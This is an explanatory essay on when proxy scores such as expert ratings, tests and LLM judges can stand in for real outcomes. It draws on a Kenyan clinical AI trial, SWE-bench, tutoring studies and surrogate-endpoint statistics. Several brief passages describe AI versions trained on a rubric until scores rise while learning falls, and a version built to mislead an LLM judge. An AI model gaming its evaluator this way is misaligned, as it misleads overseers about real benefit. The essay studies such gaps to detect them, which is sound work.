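*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a trial designed around patient outcomes, which ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because a clinician who had learned from its alerts would carry that knowledge over to patients seen without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

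The table gives odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means higher odds with the tool. If half of the treatment plans written without the tool reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.71 means that 63% reached it with the tool.

| Measure | Odds ratio with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
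| Notes rated comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The physicians' overall ratings clearly improved with the tool, but the specific treatment decisions did not. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, 46% received proper treatment without the tool and 42% with it, including cases where the clinician correctly withheld antibiotics. These groups were small (170 and 145 patients), so the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, if treatment plans were much better, one would hope to see some improvement in the prescriptions.

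Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about $0.15 per patient (interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost $0.04. This benefit could be measured without ratings.

### Why the raw rates point the other way

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, but a model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians gives an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

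Suppose a clinic with sicker patients has a failure rate of 4% without the tool and 3% with it, while another clinic has rates of 1% and 0.75%. The tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics. But if 60% of the patients treated with the tool attend the first clinic, compared with 30% of those treated without it, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without.

Patients in the trial were spread unevenly in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each was very imprecise.

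The adjustment is reasonable, but reports of the trial could give opposite impressions depending on which figures they used. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from the trial team's side, gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Readers need both the adjusted and raw figures, along with the confidence interval.

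### How many patients it would take

A trial may miss a real benefit if too few patients have the outcome. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of getting that far. The terms in square brackets measure how much a yes-or-no outcome varies between patients.

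For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800.

The trial would need about 21,600 patients in total, before accounting for clustering, which is the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues assumed clustering would multiply the number needed by 1.5, which raises the total to 32,400.

| Failure rate without and with the tool | Patients per arm before clustering | Total with clustering |
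|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| 2.0% and 1.74% | 42,600 | 128,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the first row, with some allowance for patients lost to follow-up. The benefit they planned for was too large, since very few changes to primary care halve the rate at which treatment fails. With about 4,650 patients per arm, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The researchers attributed the trial's limited precision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2%, as they had expected.

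The last row assumes that treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. That figure could be too high, because some failures have nothing to do with errors, or too low, if the tool is best at catching the errors that matter most. The trial had only about an 11% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is close to the total in the table.

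Researchers could reduce follow-up by concentrating on visits where the tool raises an alert. In the 2025 study, the tool also ran silently for clinicians without access and logged the alerts it would have shown, so researchers could compare visits with a red alert across the two groups. Diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in those visits, twice the fall across all visits. If 5% of such visits ended in treatment failure and the tool prevented a quarter of those failures, 4,200 flagged visits per arm would be enough to detect the difference, before accounting for clustering. The comparison would be imperfect because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of their visits that began with one fell from 45% to 35%. The remaining flagged visits may have been harder.

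### No benefit, or one too small to see

The result is compatible with the tool having no benefit for patients within two weeks, and also with it preventing more than 40% of treatment failures. The trial rules out little other than the halving of treatment failures it was designed to detect.

Within that range, the evidence slightly favours a small benefit. Based on the adjusted odds ratio and its interval, the trial's result is about two and a half times as likely if the tool prevents 13% of failures as if it prevents none. This is weak evidence, and a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced. The 2025 study also favoured a benefit, with 3.8% of patients not feeling better against 4.3% in the comparison group, but it used a different outcome and only a minority of patients responded.

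When a bad outcome is rare, there is little room for improvement. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, notes in the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre announcement that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves. If 98% of patients recover without trouble, even a perfect tool could improve this outcome for only one in fifty. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, so they may have had less to fix than other clinics.

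Some benefits could appear after the 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described to NPR a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. The tool advised checking his heart because his pulse was high, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If a clinician had missed the defect and sent him home, he might still have seemed well two weeks later. High blood pressure also does its damage over years, but the trial gives no sign that the tool led clinicians to find more long-term illness in general. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients with the tool and 5.5% without it.

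Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving clinicians the tool, which is what a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. It may understate the effect the advice could have if clinicians followed it more often.

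### Experts also judged the outcome

Agweyu and colleagues defined treatment failure broadly. It included deaths, other adverse events, and patients who returned with unresolved symptoms or needed unplanned care at a higher level. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which someone has to judge. The six physicians who rated the notes also decided these cases. Two of them reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreements they could not resolve through discussion.

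The measure of Y therefore contains some of the same expert opinion as X. If the physicians and the language model shared a mistaken idea of good prescribing, both the ratings and the outcome could favour the tool. The physicians judged the outcome without knowing which clinicians had the tool, but this would not correct a shared mistake. This bias would tend to make the tool look better, so it is unlikely to explain why the trial found no benefit, though it would be a greater concern if the trial had found one.

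Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on the panel's opinion, but only 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the tool group were admitted or died. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

In the Kenyan trial, the proxy, physicians' ratings of the notes, improved, but the effect on patients is still uncertain because nearly 10,000 patients were too few to confirm a benefit. The trial is therefore not an established case of proxy alignment without impact alignment. However, a clinic that had looked only at the ratings would have been sure that patients benefited.

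### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

A study of research ideas shows the gap between rating and result more clearly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used ideas for research on language models that experts had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the others. The raters had given the AI's ideas higher scores.

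The researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out one idea each, randomly assigned from the topics that person knew. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the idea but not its central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. All scores are out of 10.

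| Quality | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored it accordingly. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method beat the alternatives, what resources it needed and which comparisons were missing.

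Human ideas were ahead at the end, but with so few projects, that lead could be chance. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the lead look significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project share one set of results, much as lessons by the same teacher share one learning gain. It is safer to conclude that the AI's early advantage disappeared.

The early scores were also little use for picking out the best ideas of either kind. Their correlations with the later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for the AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ones. With 24 ideas, a correlation must be above about 0.4 or below about −0.4 to be more than two standard errors from zero, so none of these is reliably positive or negative. On average, the experts' early scores for the human ideas were close to the later ones, except for the overall score, but their early scores for the AI ideas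 were higher than the later ones.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas might have contributed. They spent about 94 hours on an AI idea and 113 on a human one. Six AI ideas called for studies with human participants or raters, but people ran cheaper automatic tests instead, and reviewers marked down at least one of the resulting papers for this. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions, and reviewers thought people had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully.

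This result is the closest parallel to a worker that does well on the proxy but not on the outcome. Experts rated the AI's ideas above the human ones, but the advantage disappeared when the ideas were tested. The outcome was still measured by expert scores, though this time the experts could see experimental results. A later outcome, such as whether other researchers adopted the methods, could give a different result. The ideas were also limited to ways of prompting language models, and newer AI systems may be better at judging what will work.

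### Code that passes its tests

In software, the proxy is often an automated check rather than an expert's rating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model counts as solving one if its code change passes the project's tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked whether maintainers of such projects would accept the models' changes.

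Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers are evidently inconsistent, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, scored 50%.

Even on that scale, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests. About half of the changes that passed would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could correct fairly easily. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem at all.

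Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests attached to a change are sometimes too strict because their writers wanted to check one particular solution, so a correct answer that works differently may fail. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

The models had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, which human developers normally do. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe quick progress since then, and growing difficulty in measuring it, in METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 24-point gap is therefore best read as a finding about the 2024 and 2025 models. The gap showed some sign of widening over time, but that trend largely vanished when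 METR kept only the models that were the best when released.

This is a related failure, but here the proxy was an automatic test and the standard was an expert's opinion, which is the proxy in lesson scoring. A maintainer's approval is stronger evidence than a passed test, but it does not establish that the software is more useful to anyone.

The time developers take is a more direct outcome. In an experiment with data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why it no longer trusts the figures. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expect the most from the tools are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment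 would underestimate how much the tools help. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part, and timing became unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

The same thing could happen in schools and clinics, because few people who depend on a tool will agree to go without it for a study. A fair comparison is much easier to run while the tool is being introduced. Penda ran one by giving the tool to half of its clinicians first.

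Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 software firms. Coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Lines of code were a poor measure of output long before AI, and no expert rated the code, so the study doesn't test agreement with experts. But it suggests that a gain at one stage of work can be lost before it reaches customers.

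### Practice scores and unaided tests

To study how AI tutoring affects learning, Hamsa Bastani and others tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils had an ordinary chat window, some had a version that gave hints, based on teachers' advice, instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the hint version than without AI.

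All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as pupils without AI. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have approved both, although one made pupils worse at working alone and the other made no measurable difference.

The proxy here was the pupil's own score on the practice problems, so this failure is also related to the one in lesson scoring but isn't an example of it. The cause is probably simpler too. A pupil who can ask for the answer gets the mark without doing the thinking that practice is meant to encourage.

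Other tutoring trials have found real gains. Greg Kestin and others at Harvard had 194 physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Each student served as their own comparison, with half using the tutor for the first topic and half for the second. The tutor's designers had set it up to work through problems one step at a time without giving away the solution. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, according to tests given soon after each lesson. Those tests did not measure how much the students still knew at the end of the term.

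## Deciding when a rubric may stand in for the outcome

The Kenyan trial would have needed about 130,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, and the clinics would probably have moved on to a newer model before researchers finished following them. Developers who release a version every few months cannot run an outcome trial for each one, so they want to know when they can rely on a better rubric score instead. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, because a trial that waits for deaths can take years longer than one that uses a surrogate endpoint such as tumour size. Their tests apply to AI if we treat model versions as the treatments and check whether the versions that improve rubric scores also improve outcomes.

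### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too.

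The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in June 1987. According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly and then randomised only those who responded, so the treatment had worked for every randomised patient, as judged by the proxy. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and later stopped a third, moricizine, because of excess deaths.

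The extra beats helped identify patients at risk, much as a good grader identifies weak lessons. But they failed as a target for treatment, because a drug can suppress them without removing the underlying risk and can add new risks. Safety data from before the trial had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review.

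The same distinction applies when the proxy is an AI system's prediction. A model may predict heart failure accurately from scans, but its predictions can replace the real outcome in a drug trial only if the drug changes the risk through something the model captures, as *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out.

### Prentice's criteria

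Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if a test for any effect of the treatment on it is also a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four conditions for checking this. For an AI system, with X and Y still standing for the rubric score and the outcome, Z is the version of the model, and f(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with a given score:

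1. The version affects the score: f(X | Z) ≠ f(X).
2. The version affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
3. The score is related to the outcome: f(Y | X) ≠ f(Y).
4. Once we know the score, knowing the version adds nothing about the outcome: f(Y | X, Z) = f(Y | X).

Most sensible rubrics meet condition 3. Condition 2 is awkward because it requires an effect on the outcome, and a developer who had already shown one would have less need for a proxy. Condition 4 is the hardest to meet, because among lessons with the same score, classes must learn equally well whichever version wrote the plan.

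Suppose two versions of a model each write plans for 100 lessons, and raters score each lesson high or low. The figures are invented, and gains are measured in test points.

| Version | Share rated high | Average gain, rated high | Average gain, rated low | Average gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| New | 80% | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

Condition 4 fails here. At either rating, classes gained two points less with the new version than with the old one, perhaps because the new plans leave less time for practice. If the condition had held, the new version's classes would have gained 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 points on average.

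Prentice shows how hard the condition is to meet by asking whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death as the outcome in screening trials. Women without such a diagnosis must have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, which calls for a broad definition of "advanced". But women with one must be equally likely to die whether or not they had screening, which calls for a narrow definition. A pass mark for medical answers has a similar problem, because answers with the same result, pass or fail, must be equally safe whichever version wrote them.

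A study also cannot prove that condition 4 holds, since a small one may simply miss a difference. Some statisticians therefore estimate how much of the treatment's effect the proxy explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect on Y at equal scores) / (total effect on Y).

Despite its name, this measure is not a true proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 100%. Buyse and colleagues calculated 134% for a set of cancer trials, and the values in the table above give 1 − (−2)/(−0.8), or −150%.

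### When a better score comes with a worse outcome

The invented table is also an example of the surrogate paradox. The new version doubled the share of lessons rated high, from 40% to 80%, and under both versions highly rated lessons were associated with three more points of learning. Yet the average gain fell by 0.8 points. The increase in high ratings added 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, but the new version lowered learning by two points at every rating.

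The paradox can occur even if a version affects learning only through the quality that the rubric measures. Suppose a rubric rewards elaborate explanations, which add two points to the learning gain in 70% of classes but subtract two in the other 30%, where pupils lack the background to follow them. Making every lesson elaborate would raise the average gain by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points. But if a new version elaborates only in that 30% of classes, the average rubric score rises and the average gain falls by 0.6 points. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to this kind of unmeasured influence, here the type of class.

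*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- cases with higher scores are more likely to have good outcomes;
- the new version shifts scores upwards along the whole scale;
- at any given score, outcomes are at least as good with the new version as with the old one.

Rubric scores alone can confirm the upward shift in scores. Confirming the rest requires outcome data, including data for the new version, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting. The developer can avoid this only by learning from earlier versions how rubric gains relate to outcome gains.

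### Agreement across patients and across trials

Buyse and colleagues separate two kinds of agreement between a proxy and an outcome. Individual-level agreement compares patients: do those who do well on the proxy also do well on the outcome? They measure it by the squared correlation between the two, after removing differences between trials and between treatment groups. Trial-level agreement compares the effects of treatment. If αᵢ is the effect on the proxy in trial i and βᵢ is the effect on the outcome, a simple version is

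R²(trial) = r(α, β)².

A value of 1 means the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, while 0 means it doesn't help, at least with a straight-line prediction.

Only trial-level agreement can justify replacing the outcome for a new treatment, because only it measures what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the proxy. Patients whose cancer grows slowly may live longer because their disease was milder to begin with, and a drug that slows growth in other patients will not give them that milder disease. The bounds on correlations can't justify the replacement either, because they describe how the proxy and the outcome are related in existing cases. A single trial isn't enough, because it provides only one pair of effects, one on the proxy and one on the outcome, and a line through one point could have any slope.

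In advanced ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues tested whether the time until the disease progressed could replace survival. They divided 1,194 patients from four trials into 50 units, mostly treatment centres. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they concluded that time to progression was a valid substitute. In an eye disease, they tested whether vision after six months could replace vision after a year. The corresponding R² values were 0.69 and 0.48, which they judged too low, even though the proxy was the same measurement taken six months earlier.

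The ovarian result is hard to generalise from. Most patients died within a year of their disease progressing, so the proxy was close to being the outcome, and all four trials compared the same two combinations of drugs. Similarly, a developer might test one new version in 50 schools. If schools with higher rubric scores also had more learning, that would be encouraging for this version but would provide little evidence about the next one. Small units can also inflate trial-level agreement. Some centres in the eye trial had only two patients, so one patient who happened to do well would improve a centre's results on both measures.

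Strong trial-level agreement between a surrogate and the outcome it stands for is unusual, at least in cancer research. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival*, a review of trial-level studies, reports that most found low correlations between surrogates and survival.

### Versions of a model as trials

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level agreement to products built on language models, treating each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, as a trial. Developers usually check whether a model judge agrees with people about individual answers, or whether a benchmark ranks models as people do. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will also improve outcomes for users.

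*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that benchmark data alone cannot establish whether a proxy tracks a real outcome. In one study it cites, health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help, but the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

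Schultzberg also proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level agreement are independent. The score might account for the whole effect on the outcome within each comparison without gains on the score predicting gains on the outcome across comparisons. This could happen if a one-point rubric gain went with a gain of two test points for one change and a loss of two for another.

In an invented example, a company makes six versions of a model that writes lesson plans. It makes A, B and C by improving the prompt or the teaching materials the model draws on, and D, E and F by training the model on the rubric score for increasingly long periods. A lottery then assigns each class to the original model or one of the six versions. The table gives each version's results relative to the original.

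| Version | How the company made it | Change in rubric score | Change in learning gain (test points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small change to the prompt | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | Rewritten prompt | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| C | Better teaching materials | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| D | Short training on the rubric | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| E | Longer training on the rubric | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| F | Longest training on the rubric | +1.1 | −0.6 |

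Suppose also that within each version's group, the correlation between a lesson's score and its class's learning is 0.5, much stronger than observers achieved in real classrooms. An evaluator who had only this individual-level correlation would choose F, the version with the highest rubric score, and pupils would learn less than with the original model.

Across the six versions, the correlation between the change in rubric score and the change in test score is −0.67. If the company reported only R², which is 0.45, readers could mistake the result for moderate trial-level agreement. A straight line fitted to A, B and C gives about two test points for each rubric point. It predicts a gain of 2.2 test points for F, which lost 0.6. On this evidence, the rubric might be a reasonable guide to another change of prompt, but the company should not use it to choose among versions trained on the rubric.

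Even that conclusion is tentative. With six versions, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and three versions of each kind are far too few to establish a rule. The trial would also be large. If learning gains vary between classes with a standard deviation of three points, each of the seven groups needs 450 classes for the differences between groups to have a standard error of 0.2, or 3,150 classes in total. Checking a rubric this way requires a larger trial than testing one version, so it is worthwhile only if the company expects to judge many later versions by the rubric.

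### Release, reject or test

With data on enough past changes, a developer can calculate how large a gain on the score makes it reasonably safe to release a change without an outcome trial. Schultzberg's method sets two thresholds. The developer releases changes that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and tests the rest on the outcome. In an illustration with a true trial-level R² of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the thresholds are +2.94 and −3.02 percentage points. The rule would release 14% of changes and reject 6%, so 80% would still need an outcome trial even though the proxy is fairly good.

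The thresholds are only as reliable as the past results used to set them. In simulations that aimed to keep mistakes to at most 5% of released changes, rules based on 100 past changes missed the target 20% of the time, and rules based on 400 missed it 6% of the time. Noise in past results also hides real agreement. In the same illustration, an analysis that didn't correct for this noise would find an R² of only 0.24.

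A more serious problem is a judge that treats two versions differently. Suppose the old version answers 63% of questions well and the new one 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either version. It recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are then

old: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

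new: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%.

A real improvement of two points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point, and adding more questions would only make this wrong estimate more precise. People need to label samples of answers from both versions to detect the error.

The past changes must also resemble the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. There is no trial-level agreement between the two measures within either kind, but combining the kinds gives an R² of 0.81 because one tends to do better on both measures. A company that combined small prompt changes with major model upgrades could get a similarly misleading result, because upgrades usually improve both measures.

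Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments in which a news site had tested alternative headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline explained what the article offered, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023. The threshold for releasing a headline without a test was a rating difference of 134 points, but the largest difference the scale allows is 100, so every headline would have needed a test. A clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one, so the weak relation is unsurprising and is little evidence about better-matched proxies. The result does show that the method can rule out a precise measure that doesn't predict the outcome.

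### Combining several early measures

A single score is easier to raise without improving the outcome than several different measures are. Economists have a method for combining them, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index*. A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. It uses two sets of data: older records that contain the short-term measures and the outcome, and a new experiment that contains only the short-term measures. In the simplest case, the analyst estimates from the older records how much each measure contributes to the prediction, then multiplies those weights by the effects in the experiment:

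predicted effect on Y = w₁ × (effect on measure 1) + w₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Suppose that in past lessons, each extra rubric point predicted one more point on the end-of-year test, and each extra point on a quiz given two weeks after the lesson predicted half a point more, with the other measure held constant in each case. If a new version raises the rubric score by 0.8 but lowers the quiz score by 2, the predicted effect is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 test points, even though someone looking only at the rubric would have favoured releasing it.

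The prediction equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Assignment to the new version must be random, or as good as random once the analyst adjusts for earlier differences. The short-term measures must together meet Prentice's demanding condition. The relation between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability.

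They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-term results were already known. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from other Californian sites and the first six quarters of Riverside data predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect on employment would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the benefit faded. With only one quarter of Riverside data, the index predicted 1.1.

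This result is impressive, but the case was favourable. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so the proxy was partly the outcome itself, whereas a rubric score is not part of a test result. Support for the assumptions was also mixed. Given six quarters of data, assignment to the programme no longer predicted long-term employment, as Prentice's condition requires. But Riverside still differed from the other sites by a statistically significant 1.1 points, which violates comparability. Without Prentice's condition, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

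In a larger check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions with two-month results from 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but calling every experiment inconclusive would have matched the two-month results about 79% of the time. The adoption decisions are more informative because they show how often the index picked changes that worked. Of the changes it would have led Netflix to adopt, 79% had a significant benefit at two months, and it identified 65% of all the changes that had one. An index this accurate could save a lot of waiting where mistakes do little harm, but a clinic would want a more accurate one.

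An index with added measures can still overestimate long-term effects if something unrecorded influences both the measures and the long-term outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the short-term measures carry the whole effect. Keen pupils, for example, may do well on both the quiz and the final test, which makes the quiz look more useful than it is. Using a language model as the grader adds another step that has to be valid. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes this two-step version of the problem, in which a model's output stands in for a short-term human result that itself stands in for a long-term one.

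### Human work and AI work

Even a rubric with a strong record on human work might fail on AI work. When a teacher writes a detailed, well-organised plan, the detail is also a sign that the teacher spent hours thinking about the class. A language model can produce the same detail in seconds, without any information about the class. The rubric would then give high scores for detail that used to accompany good preparation but no longer requires it. Similarly, in the study of research ideas, experts' early scores held up better for human ideas than for AI ones.

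Prentice's definition supports this objection, because it makes a surrogate valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a suitable proxy for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Switching from a human author to a model could be as large a change as switching from one type of drug to the other. But if a rubric rewards something that itself helps pupils, such as a clear worked example, the example should help them whether a person or a model wrote it. Which argument is closer to the truth probably varies by rubric item.

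The evidence that would settle it is outcomes for human and AI work with the same scores. A school system could assign human and AI plans to classes by lottery, have raters score the plans before anyone teaches them, so that a lively class cannot raise the score, and then fit the equation

Y = a + bX + cA + dXA + e,

where A is 1 for an AI plan and 0 for a human one, and e is everything else that affects the result. At a score of X, classes with AI plans learn c + dX more than classes with human plans. If c and d are both close to zero, a given score means the same thing for both. If d is negative, each additional rubric point is worth less learning when a model wrote the plan.

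With a standard deviation of three points between classes, detecting a one-point difference at equal scores would take about 140 classes in each group, and a half-point difference about 560. Showing that d is close to zero would take more classes and a wide range of scores.

A good result would apply to the versions in the study, but training a version in a new way could again break the relation between rubric scores and outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking each version against a small sample of results on the measure that matters. In their test on 4,961 prompts, the check caught a version designed to mislead the judge. They used a reference score that cost 16 times as much as the judge's. For lesson plans, the reference would have to be what pupils learned, so each check would take far longer.

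Once a company releases high-scoring versions on the rubric alone, it stops collecting outcomes for them. Its trials of borderline versions might look the same as before even if high scores gradually stopped leading to more learning. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the versions that qualify for release to an outcome trial anyway.

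## What to do once a gap is found

Suppose a school district finds that a system scores lessons much as trained raters do, but that its scores don't track learning. The district can make weaker claims about what the scores show, change how much each rubric item counts, use the scores only alongside measured outcomes, or ask the developer to include outcomes in the rubric or the training. Making weaker claims is the easiest option and should come first, because it prevents harm while the district considers the others.

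### Claim less

An accurate description of such a system might be: "Its scores correlate at 0.65 with those of trained raters on transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. No study has shown that they predict learning." A district that accepts this description should not use the scores to rank teachers, set pay, choose mentors or pick between lesson plans, and a developer should not train another model on them. These uses all assume that a higher score means more learning.

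The scores can still help when people want to know how a rater would judge a lesson, for example to find lessons that a second human rater should check. Feedback to teachers is a borderline case, because advice on raising a score assumes that raising it will help pupils. A tool could avoid that assumption by showing teachers the relevant passages of the transcript without a score.

Even the smaller claim has limits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run significance tests on a judge's raw scores, however well the judge agrees with people. Suppose a judge copies the human scores exactly, except that it adds a tenth of a standard deviation to the scores of lessons from a new curriculum. If half the lessons use that curriculum, the judge's correlation with the human scores is 0.999. But if the district compares 1,000 lessons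 from each curriculum, and the curricula are equally good, the judge's scores will show a statistically significant advantage for the new one about 60% of the time.

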